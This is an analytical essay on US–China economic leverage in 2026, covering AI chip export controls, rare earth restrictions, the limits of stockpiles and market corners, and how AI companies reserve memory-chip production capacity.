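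The United States first restricted sales of finished AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department set the conditions in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, and the chips needed independent testing and faced a 25% tariff when they passed through US territory. Trump never approved sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

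The H200 decision came about six weeks after Busan, but it may not have been another concession won with rare earths. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for it for months, arguing that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, also defended the sales as good for the American technology industry. Both would be reasons to allow the sales even if China had no rare earths.

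China then turned down most of the chips. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began admitting some in August, case by case, while its own chipmakers took over the market (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips.

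Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, attributes Beijing's restrictions to wanting to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. This is Hirschman's influence effect from the buyer's side. A country that builds its AI industry on imported chips lets the seller threaten to cut off supply later, so it may refuse chips it could use. China may also simply have wanted to protect its own chipmakers' sales, and the two motives are hard to tell apart because both would lead to the same policy.

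On 19 November the United States also restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence for these chips if it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need a licence, because American officials suspect that chips sent there end up in China.

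The United States and China both claim authority over goods made in other countries because of the materials or technology used to make them. The American claim is stronger in practice because TSMC and Nvidia would lose much more by defying the United States than by giving up Chinese customers. China's claim is untested because China suspended its rule on foreign-made goods before it took effect.

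### How the two chokepoints restrain each other

In the bargaining example, the ability to retaliate cut the supplier's gain from about 200 to 50. The threat of retaliation also helps explain why neither China nor the United States has fully used its controls. China could stop a good deal of American manufacturing, but it would risk losing American software, chip-making tools and its largest single-country export market. The United States could try to cut off all three, but its car and weapons factories might run out of magnets.

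Losing magnets does harm much faster than losing chips. A car factory uses up magnets every day and stops soon after deliveries stop. A data centre keeps its chips for years, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind gradually.

Suppose that losing Chinese magnets would cost the United States 30 in the first month, and that the loss would shrink by 0.5 a month as new plants opened. Losing access to advanced chips would cost China only 1 in the first month, but the loss would grow by 1 a month as rivals pulled ahead. The total losses would then be:

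| Time since both cutoffs began | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 173 | 21 |
| 40 months | 810 | 820 |
| 5 years | 915 | 1,830 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern fits what has happened so far. China's licences stopped car production within weeks, while four years of American chip controls have left Chinese models some months behind. China has the advantage in a short crisis, particularly over an American president who faces voters soon. A government willing to wait several years might conclude that the United States had the stronger position, if computing power is worth as much as the example assumes.

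The balance also leaves room for smaller restrictions. The United States announced its data centre rule on 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but eight days later it still extended the suspension of its metals ban. Each side seems to judge that the other will tolerate a moderate new restriction rather than lose the truce. If either misjudges this, the suspended controls could take effect quickly, because the rules already exist and a ministry only has to let the suspension expire.

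One side could upset the balance for longer by finding a replacement for what the other restricts, because it could then use its own controls without fearing the other's. If Chinese companies learned to make EUV machines before anyone else could make enough magnets, for example, the United States would lose most of its ability to retaliate through chips. Large reserves could have a similar effect for as long as they lasted.

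American leverage is also vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, because it depends on factories there, only about 160 kilometres from the Chinese mainland. A blockade could stop TSMC's exports to everyone. China would lose little that it hasn't already lost to export controls, while the United States would lose most of its supply of advanced chips. The United States would also need rare earths for weapons just when China had the most reason to withhold them.

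China's government controls its own rare earth refineries, while the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to restrict chip exports. The Dutch and Taiwanese have cooperated so far, but each new American rule reduces their companies' sales. They also need Chinese magnets, so China can put pressure on them separately.

### How long the leverage lasts

China and Japan had an earlier version of this dispute. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands both countries claim. Shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, although Chinese officials denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within weeks. China also tightened its export quotas for all buyers that year, and some rare earth prices rose as much as tenfold.

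Japan responded by using less rare earth material and funding a new source. Its total demand for rare earths is now 30% lower than in 2010, according to the IEA. A government-backed company put about 200 million Australian dollars into Lynas, which mines in Australia, refines in Malaysia and supplies magnet makers in Japan. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's quotas, and China removed them.

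China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% before the dispute to about 60% roughly a decade later, by common estimates. This shows that a determined buyer can escape part of its dependence, though slowly by the standards of a trade dispute. The hardest part to escape remained. Lynas mainly produced light rare earths, and Japan continued to rely on China for nearly all of its dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy rare earths. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. These goods include rare earths, so Japan again faced the threat of a cutoff more than 15 years after the first dispute.

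The years after 2010 also show how a dominant supplier can recover. High prices attracted new mines, and then prices fell. Molycorp, which owned the only large rare earth mine in the United States, went bankrupt in 2015. The market is so small that a few new producers can create a glut, and buyers who had sought alternatives tend to go back to the cheapest seller once the crisis is over. Competitors can fail this way without anyone deliberately driving them out, although a government that controls most of the supply could do so.

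The current effort is bigger than Japan's and has produced some results. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia account for the recent fall in China's refining share. MP Materials in the United States and Neo Performance Materials in Estonia both opened magnet plants in 2025. But buyers outside China are still far from able to do without Chinese supplies. The table shows the share of their demand for magnet rare earths that suppliers outside China and Myanmar can meet at each stage. The right-hand column compares the output the IEA expects from existing and announced projects with projected demand of about 60,000 tonnes in 2035.

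| Stage | Current capacity | 2035, if all announced projects open |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 45% | over 80% |
| Refining | 20% | roughly 60% |
| Magnets | 14% | 30% |

The formula from the previous section can turn these numbers into rough estimates of leverage. Take an industry that spends 1% of its costs on magnets and can hardly replace them, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.05. If China stopped all supplies and buyers had no reserves, the industry would lose about 75% of its output if other suppliers could meet only 20% of its needs, and about 24% if they could meet 60%. China's leverage could therefore fall by two-thirds while it still refined most of the world's rare earths.

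Magnet production is a narrower stage than refining. With 14% of the magnets it needs, the same industry would lose about 82% of its output, and with 30% it would still lose about 62%. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would match China's rare earth production within ten months, which is hard to reconcile with any of these figures.

Using fewer magnets might help as much as making more of them. If manufacturers outside China cut their needs by 30%, as Japan did, the planned magnet plants would cover about 43% of demand in 2035 instead of 30%. The loss in the example would fall from 62% to about 45%, which would still be a disaster for a car industry. On current plans, China is therefore likely to keep substantial leverage over magnet users well into the 2030s.

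## What a stockpile can and cannot do

The estimates of what a magnet cut-off would cost assumed that buyers had no stockpiles. A stockpile can keep buyers supplied for a while after a supplier stops selling. It can also let someone corner the market by hoarding so much of a good that others must pay the hoarder's price or go without.

A defensive stockpile protects a country fully only if it outlasts the replacement time, which is how long buyers need to find another supplier, a substitute or a design that avoids the input. If a country has a one-year supply of magnets and the replacement time is three years, it still faces two years of shortage.

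A reserve that fails this test can still help in a dispute. In the previous section's invented example of a double cut-off, the United States loses more than China in total until about month 40. Six months of magnets in storage would spare it the first 173 of its losses. Its total losses would then be lower than China's for the first seven months and again from month 33 onwards, so China would no longer have the advantage in a short crisis.

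### How long a stock lasts

If demand stays at *D* a year, a stock *S* lasts *S*/*D* years. Now suppose that demand grows continuously at rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has reached *D*e^(*gt*). Users will by then have consumed a total of *D*(e^(*gt*) − 1)/*g*. The stock runs out when this total equals *S*, which gives:

*t* = ln(1 + *gS*/*D*)/*g*

When demand doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69. A stock that would cover three years of constant demand then lasts about 1.6 years. The table gives other cases, in years.

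| Cover at constant demand | Demand doubles every 5 years | Doubles every year | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Adding to a stockpile gains less time when demand grows faster. Doubling a reserve always extends it by less than one doubling time of demand, so if demand doubles every three months, a government that doubles its reserve gains less than three months.

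Other suppliers can make a reserve last longer, because it only has to cover the demand they don't meet. If they meet 80% of demand, a stock equal to one year of total demand lasts five years. But if demand doubles every year and their output stays the same, it lasts only about 15 months. Rationing helps more when demand is growing. If a government keeps a stock equal to three years of total demand for essential users who make up a tenth of that demand, it lasts 30 years if their demand is constant and about four and a half years if it doubles every year.

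Demand for a major metal has never doubled every year for long, but some models of automated industry imply growth that fast. A government that measures its reserve in days of current demand could therefore badly misjudge how long it will last once an industrial boom begins. If demand doubled every year, a reserve meant to last the eight years it typically takes to open a new rare earth mine would have to hold about 370 years' worth of today's demand, which is more than anyone will store. The boom would have to run mostly on new production, and a stockpile would matter mainly in the first year or two, while the first factories and robots were being built.

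### What keeps in a warehouse

Copper and silver keep more or less indefinitely, but other materials are harder to store in a useful form. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* points out that raw ore is of little use in a crisis if the plants that process it are in China, and that refined material degrades and has to be replaced regularly. Replacing it is difficult if the only seller is the country the reserve is meant to protect against.

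Electricity is hard to store in large amounts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, and batteries to store one day's supply would cost $3.6 billion, assuming $150 per kilowatt-hour. Fuel is much easier to store, so a country worried about its electricity supply would do better to stockpile gas, coal or uranium and keep spare power stations.

A stockpile cannot store know-how either. A magnet factory can keep spare parts, but it may still need people who can repair its machines. In August 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported persistent industry rumours that China was preventing its engineers from travelling abroad to service Chinese-made equipment in Western magnet plants. If the rumours are true, some of the plants meant to replace Chinese magnets depend on Chinese engineers for servicing, and a reserve of metal would not change that.

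AI chips store well but lose value as better ones arrive. If each year's new chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar, an unused chip would be worth about 71% of its purchase price after one year and 36% after three. The loss is smaller for a country that can't buy newer chips, because its stockpiled chips remain the best it can get, but it still falls behind rivals that are buying the newer ones.

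AI chips in boxes are a stock, like the H200s that Beijing left waiting in Hong Kong. Once installed and connected to power, they are capacity, because they produce computing every day. Running them does not use them up, so the coverage formula does not apply. If a country has as much computing as its rivals when a cut-off begins, and the rivals double theirs every year, it will have an eighth as much as they do after three years, even if none of its chips fail. Better software could get more out of the same chips, but the rivals will probably have better software too.

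This gives a country that fears a chip embargo a reason to install chips as fast as it can power them rather than store them. A stockpile also cannot replace the factories that made it, because chips can help design other chips but cannot manufacture them.

### The reserves that exist in 2026

The National Defense Stockpile, which Congress created in 1939, is the main American reserve of materials for war. The value of its holdings fell from nearly $24 billion in 1990, adjusted for inflation, to $912 million in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Stockpile Gap*. The government can release them only in war or a declared national emergency. To use them during a peacetime cut-off, like China's in 2025, the president would have to declare an emergency, and the armed forces would then have less left for the next one.

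The stockpile is far too small for its planners' base case, a year of fighting followed by three years of rebuilding. According to the Atlantic Council's *Can Project Vault fortify the US industrial base against mineral chokepoints?*, the 2023 holdings would have covered less than half of the military's shortfalls and less than a tenth of essential civilian ones. The paper attributes the poor coverage to the large share of the stockpile that is unprocessed ore. That is surely part of the problem, but lack of money looks like the bigger part. In 2024 the congressional auditor GAO reported a Pentagon estimate that closing every identified shortfall would cost $18.5 billion, about 20 times the value of the materials in the stockpile. More than 90% of the materials that were short had at most one American supplier.

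The Pentagon has since started buying much more. It committed $2 billion to stockpile purchases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Puts $2B Toward National Defense Stockpile Materials*. It has not disclosed the quantities, the suppliers or how much of the money it has spent, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump mobilise 2 milliards $ pour préparer son industrie à la guerre* (2026) notes. For the following year it asked Congress for another $18 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

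Buying can be difficult even when the money is available. In August 2026 the agency that runs the stockpile cancelled a tender for up to $300 million of battery-grade lithium carbonate without giving a reason, a year after cancelling one for cobalt. More broadly, Liguid (2026) writes in *US Military Scraps US$300 Million Lithium Carbonate Purchase* that the United States can refine little ore and so needs to store processed material, but Chinese exporters have to tell their government who the buyer is and what the material is for. China can then refuse shipments that would weaken its threats.

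Project Vault, which President Trump announced in February 2026, is a separate reserve for civilian manufacturers. The US Export-Import Bank is lending it up to $10 billion, and private investors are adding nearly $2 billion. Member companies choose the materials they need, commit to buying them at a set price, and pay for storage and interest. In normal times they can draw on their own materials if they replace what they take, and in a major disruption they can use the whole stockpile, according to Mondaq's *Breaking China's Stranglehold*. Private managers run the reserve, and the bank has only an observer on the board, according to Fastmarkets' *How Project Vault is being built*.

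These rules protect members rather than the whole economy. The Atlantic Council's *Key questions on how Project Vault can secure minerals supplies* explains that Vault sells materials back only to the companies that committed to buy them. Boeing can afford the fees, but a small firm that makes one part for Boeing may be unable to. An aircraft with one part missing can't leave the factory.

Vault has barely begun to fill. In October 2026 the trading company Mercuria delivered the first trial shipment, 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper, according to Shanghai Metals Market. The United States uses very roughly 1.7 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so the shipment would last it two or three days. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by the Center on Global Energy Policy, estimates that a 60-day supply would cost $4.9 billion, about 40% of Vault's budget. Copper seems a poor use of the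 money, because many countries sell it. The same sum would buy much more protection if spent on rare earths or gallium, because those markets are small and China dominates them.

But much of the supply of those metals is Chinese. Vault will at first buy from anywhere, including China, and will favour American and allied producers only later, according to *US critical mineral inventory plan includes buying China metals*. Its future funding is also uncertain, because the Export-Import Bank's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (The National, *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, 2026).

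Japan has had a national reserve of rare metals since 1983. Since 2020 the government has aimed to hold enough to cover 60 days of domestic consumption for most of them and around 180 days for those at greatest risk, but it does not publish how much of each it holds. A shortage of yttrium, a rare earth that protects turbine blades and chip-making tools from heat and corrosion, is now testing the country's stocks. China sent Japan only 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide in September 2026, compared with 51,000 a year earlier. Kern (2026), in *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, cites a Financial Times report that Japan was months from running out, while Lynas is not due to start producing yttrium until 2028. Even a full 180-day reserve would cover only about a quarter of a two-year wait.

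China keeps its reserves secret. Estimates put its stockpiles of grain, minerals, gas and oil at between 35% and 133% of annual demand, or about four to sixteen months' worth, according to the Atlantic Council. That range is wide and covers very different goods, so it gives little indication of how much of any one metal China holds. China has little need to stockpile rare earths, but it mines only a small share of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel, so reserves of those would matter more in a conflict. Secrecy may itself be useful, because an opponent that doesn't know how long China's stocks will last can't tell how long to maintain a blockade.

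### How hoarding makes a shortage worse

Each buyer who expects a cut-off has good reason to stock up. But if producers can't expand quickly, buyers as a group can build stocks only by using less, and they bid up the price until some of them do. Suppose an input makes up 1% of costs and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.05. If hoarders take 10% of the supply off the market, the substitution formula implies that the price rises almost eightfold, even though no supplier has withheld anything.

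Something like this happened, more mildly, in the summer of 2026. China's suspension of its October 2025 controls was due to end on 10 November, and buyers feared that China would not extend it. From June to mid-August, the price of erbium, which is used in lasers and fibre-optic equipment, rose by more than 50% in Europe and about 40% in China. China had not refused licences, cut quotas or blocked shipments, according to Crux Investor's *Limited Ex-China Supply Drives Rare Earth Prices to 5x Levels*. Antena 3, citing the price-reporting company Argus, reported that prices within China had risen since June by about a quarter for holmium and three-quarters for ytterbium. China later extended the suspension.

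The hoarders had good reason to buy early. China was still exporting these metals, so their purchases added to the stock outside China, which would have helped them if the controls had returned. But the controls did not return, and the hoarders had paid a high price, as had firms that needed erbium that summer. The extension was also short, so buyers soon faced another deadline.

Yttrium, unlike ytterbium, is still under the April 2025 licences, so its price reflects a real shortage as well as fear. In November 2026 it cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. Hoarding makes such a shortage hard to measure. Jacobs reported in *The world is running out of yttrium* that, in late 2025, industry estimates of the yttrium stored outside China ranged from one to twelve months of consumption. An Argus analyst quoted by Kern said that when the market seems empty, a seller will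 suddenly discover 100 tonnes in a warehouse and ask $1 million a tonne.

Buyers' own governments can also set off a rush. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) reports that one price assessment for terbium rose 41% in the week to 1 October 2026, because American buyers wanted supplies that would satisfy the Pentagon's ban on Chinese magnet materials, which applies from January. Defence companies fear that Project Vault will have a similar effect when it starts buying scarce materials in bulk, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The best time to fill a reserve is when buyers are not worried about supply, but legislatures are hardest to persuade to fund one then.

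### Why corners usually fail

Someone who wants power over others, rather than protection, might try to buy up a material and refuse to sell except at a very high price. The best-known modern attempt was in silver. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers from a Texas oil family, began buying it in the early 1970s. By the beginning of 1980, they and their partners held close to 200 million ounces, by common estimates, partly as metal and partly as futures contracts (promises to deliver silver at a later date). That was more than half of a year's world mine production.

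Most futures traders settle in cash rather than take delivery of the metal. The Hunts demanded the silver itself, so anyone who had promised to deliver it had to find some or pay whatever the Hunts would accept to cancel the contract. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to about $50 in January 1980, then fell below $11 by 27 March.

The corner failed for three reasons that reinforced one another, the first of which was new supply. With silver at $50 an ounce, families took their cutlery, coins and tea sets to dealers, who sent them to be melted down. The Hunts had bought a large share of the silver on the market, but households held far more, and the Hunts would have had to buy that too to keep the price up.

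On 7 January 1980 COMEX, the main American silver market, also limited how many contracts one trader could hold. Two weeks later it allowed traders only to close existing positions, so almost nobody could place a new bet on a higher price. Some of the exchange's board members worked for firms that stood to lose if silver kept rising, so the Hunts had some grounds for calling this unfair, but they could not stop it.

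Finally, the Hunts had borrowed heavily. The rate that American banks charged their best customers rose from just under 12% in early 1979 to about 19% in March 1980. At that rate, the price of silver had to rise by almost a fifth every year to cover the interest. When the price fell instead, their brokers demanded more cash as security. In late March the Hunts missed a payment of more than $100 million, and a group of banks had to lend them $1.1 billion to keep their collapse from bringing down others. Both brothers filed for bankruptcy in 1988, the year a jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the market.

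A government could avoid two of these problems. It can buy with its own money, and no commodity exchange can force it to sell. New supply is harder to avoid, because higher prices make more mining, recycling and substitution profitable. The government would have to keep buying the new output at the high price it had created, and when it sold, the price would collapse. Hoarding might work for a few years with a material that has no scrap to recycle and takes a long time to replace. It would be harder with AI chips, because each new generation supplies better chips than those in the stockpile.

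China has a stronger position in rare earths than a buyer who corners a market, because it controls the refineries. It can create a shortage by slowing exports and end it by issuing licences, without having to store material or borrow to buy it.

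## Firms that reserve or buy production capacity

A company can control an input without storing it, by paying a factory to reserve several years of output or by buying the factory. Rivals may then struggle to get the product even if no government has restricted it. Since late 2025 AI companies have reserved large amounts of memory chip production, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has reportedly sought money to buy factories.

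### How a firm controls output it does not own

The main arrangements bind buyers and sellers to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What the buyer owes | What the seller owes | How it can shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | It may scare other buyers into ordering early |
| Long-term purchase contract | Payment for an agreed amount, often even if the buyer no longer wants it | Delivery of that amount | Less output is left for others |
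| Prepayment | Money in advance | Later delivery or a refund | Firms without spare cash cannot match it |
| Option | A fee | Capacity, if the buyer asks for it | Rivals cannot rely on that capacity, even if the buyer never uses it |
| Exclusive supply | Whatever the seller demands in return | A refusal to sell to some or all others | Rivals lose the supplier altogether |

A letter of intent can contain a few binding terms, such as confidentiality, but it rarely obliges anyone to buy or deliver. Prepayment can help rivals as well as hurt them, because a supplier may use the money to build a plant it would not otherwise have built.

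An exclusive supply agreement is the most direct way for a firm to shut out competitors. In the early twentieth century, the American aluminium company Alcoa got several power companies to agree not to sell electricity to any other aluminium maker. Smelting aluminium takes huge amounts of electricity, so these agreements kept competitors away whether or not Alcoa used the power itself. A court decree ended them in 1912.

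### When a reservation harms competition

In competition economics, a firm forecloses its rivals when it weakens competition by denying them inputs or customers they need, or by granting access only on bad terms. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced the term "raising rivals' costs" in 1983 to describe pushing up competitors' costs in order to charge more or take their customers. This can be profitable even if it is expensive and no rival goes out of business.

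Buying a lot raises concerns about foreclosure when rivals can't find comparable supplies elsewhere and the buyer faces weaker competition as a result. A large purchase is not foreclosure in itself, because every purchase leaves less for other buyers.

Contracts can also raise other buyers' costs without anyone intending it. Suppose a factory makes 100 chips a month, of which long-term customers have reserved 65. If a fault cuts output by 5, those customers still get their 65 and everyone else gets 30 instead of 35. Total output falls by 5%, but buyers without contracts lose 14% of their supply. They will then bid up the price, which hurts contract customers less if their contracts cap what they pay.

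Deliberately excluding rivals is expensive. Suppose an AI company spends $5 million on chips it doesn't need, and the resulting price rise adds $10 million to the cost of the chips it does need. It must gain more than $15 million from its rivals' difficulties to come out ahead. If it would capture only a fifth of the profit those rivals lose, they must lose more than $75 million. If it had fixed its own price beforehand, it would avoid the extra $10 million, and the threshold would fall to $25 million. Exclusion is therefore most tempting for a company that already dominates its market or has locked in its own costs.

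### What OpenAI agreed with Samsung and SK hynix

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its data centre programme. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the two companies planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes hundreds of chips. SK Group (2025) described that figure as the level OpenAI's demand might reach, and left specific volumes to further talks.

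The companies had signed letters of intent, and neither statement commits OpenAI to buy 900,000 wafers or the Korean firms to deliver them. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) calls the figure a production target rather than a binding order.

Many reports said that OpenAI had secured about 40% of the world's DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* (2025) shows that this figure comes from dividing the 900,000 wafers a month that OpenAI sought by a forecast world capacity of 2.25 million in 2025. But Burch's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, reports that a South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI was seeking that amount in 2029. If world capacity kept growing at the 8.7% annual rate that analysts forecast for 2025, it would reach about 3.1 million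 wafers a month by 2029, and OpenAI's share would be about 29%.

That would still be an unusually large amount for one customer. SK Group said that 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the whole industry's capacity for HBM, the fast memory that AI chips use. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cites a Korean report that SK hynix could make about 160,000 a month.

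The purchases reported since then are much smaller. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper's unnamed sources, reports that Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4, the latest generation, in the second half of 2026. That would take about 13,000 wafers a month, assuming 24 gigabits a chip and roughly 430 usable chips per wafer, a yield implied by Burch's figures for the previous generation. Even if larger chips and more defects raised the number to 20,000 wafers a month, that would be about 2% of the 900,000 and less than 1% of world DRAM capacity.

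OpenAI does not seem to have turned the letters into a firm order on anything like the original scale. In September 2026 a spokesperson referred to the letter with Samsung and said OpenAI had "nothing new to announce", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives and the chairman of SK Group in late October but left without announcing a new supply deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* (2026). OpenAI may have other contracts that it has not disclosed, and it also uses memory that companies such as Nvidia buy and build into their own products.

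### How much of the shortage OpenAI explains

Memory has become much more expensive since the letters. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that the contract price of one common chip for computers and servers rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while DRAM shipments grew about 4%, so the average price was about four and a half times as high. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%.

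OpenAI's needs look too small to have caused this. Burch estimates that Stargate's planned 10 gigawatts of data centres would need three million circuit boards, each carrying two Nvidia AI chips and using about half a wafer of memory. That comes to 1.5 million wafers, though Burch's article gives 3 million because it multiplies by the number of chips instead of boards. The world's factories can produce 1.5 million DRAM wafers in about 20 days. If Stargate's demand were spread over four years, it would take about 1.4% of 2025 capacity each year. Newer AI chips use more memory, and data centres also need other kinds of memory, so the true share could be several times higher and still be far below 40%.

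The general move to AI servers is a much better explanation. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026) cites projections that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, and that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet's annual spending on AI data centres will have tripled in two years to about $650 billion. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory accounts for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, partly because it is now so expensive.

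The shift to HBM also reduces how many gigabytes of memory existing factories can make. According to Burch's figures, a gigabyte of HBM takes up about 70% more silicon than a gigabyte of the low-power memory used in phones and some AI servers.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Micron raised its prices by 30% in September 2025, before OpenAI's announcement. Inventories were also falling, from 9.5 weeks of supply in July to about three weeks by early December.

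The letters may still have made the early price rise worse. Buyers who read that one customer wanted 40% of the world's DRAM had a good reason to order more straight away, much as the fear of Chinese controls made erbium buyers rush in 2026. Burch thinks the announcement pushed prices up further. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of the cloud companies' 2026 budgets, which they were drawing up that autumn. The letters probably explain some of the panic in late 2025, but little of the shortage a year later.

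Estimates of the shortage vary widely. TrendForce expects DRAM supply in 2026 to fall only 1–2% short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* (2026). This probably understates the shortage, because high prices have already driven away many phone and PC buyers. SK hynix says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. This may well overstate demand, since customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

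### Who holds the leverage in late 2026

In 2026 memory chip makers began signing binding contracts with many of their customers. Samsung's contracts usually start with a five-year term and require large advance payments, and some set a minimum price (The Korea Herald, *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*). By October Samsung had signed with ten major customers and aimed to have contracts covering 60–70% of its capacity through 2030 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*). SK hynix (2026) reported contracts with 14 customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, at prices that move with the market within an agreed range. By June Micron had long-term agreements worth $100 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion*).

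Some of the most striking announcements are less firm. SK hynix says it is "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes amounts still under negotiation (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). In July SK Group was pursuing deals worth $750 billion with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nearly $1 trillion in deals*). But Nvidia's part, worth more than $500 billion, rests on letters of intent and also covers a data centre that SK will build with Nvidia's chips (NVIDIA, 2026).

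The terms suggest that the sellers have most of the bargaining power and that none of these buyers has cornered the market. Customers are paying deposits and accepting minimum prices to secure supplies. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, up from 47% a year earlier. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise another 121% in 2027, according to Jie.

The contracts still leave some buyers worse off than others. The third quarter's price rise came mainly from North American cloud companies ordering more server memory after they finished negotiating long-term deals, according to TrendForce figures in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Contract price caps now apply to nearly half of all purchases, so buyers without a cap bear more of any further increase. The cloud companies may have ordered only because they needed the memory, but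 the effect on other buyers is much the same as if they had meant to raise those buyers' costs.

New factories should eventually ease the shortage. SK hynix expects its new M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first phase of a larger site at Yongin to operate at full scale in 2027. Samsung plans to invest about $57.5 billion in its chip division in 2026 (Mathur, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*, 2026). SK hynix has also said it will add equipment in line with confirmed demand (The Korea Herald, *SK hynix rejects peak fears after record quarter*, 2026). A five-year contract can therefore lead a supplier to add capacity it would not otherwise have built, and some of that capacity may serve the buyer's rivals.

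Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. SK hynix expects it to last through 2030, but it benefits if customers believe that and sign long contracts. According to UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, or to start falling in late 2027 if data centre construction slows sooner. If TrendForce is right, some companies will still be committed to years of purchases after memory has become easy to get.

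### Buying the factories

Owning a factory gives a firm control over whatever a contract leaves out. The owner decides what the plant makes next, which customers get supplied first in a shortage and whether competitors may use its methods. The owner also bears the loss if demand falls.

In March 2026 Jeff Bezos was in early talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers and automate them with AI, according to To Vima's *Τζεφ Μπέζος* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The fund's documents called it a "manufacturing transformation vehicle" and named chipmaking, defence and aerospace among its targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Jeff Bezos raising $100 billion to bring AI to factories?* (2026).

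The fund would use technology from Prometheus, a startup that Bezos runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj. Prometheus is developing AI that predicts how physical objects behave, such as where a metal part will crack, so that engineers can test designs without building them. According to Straight Arrow News' *Jeff Bezos wants $100 billion to push more AI into manufacturing*, the New York Times reported that one holding company would contain both the fund and the startup.

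Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* that Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026 from investors including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, at a valuation of $41 billion. That money was for the startup, while the $100 billion fund still appears to be a proposal.

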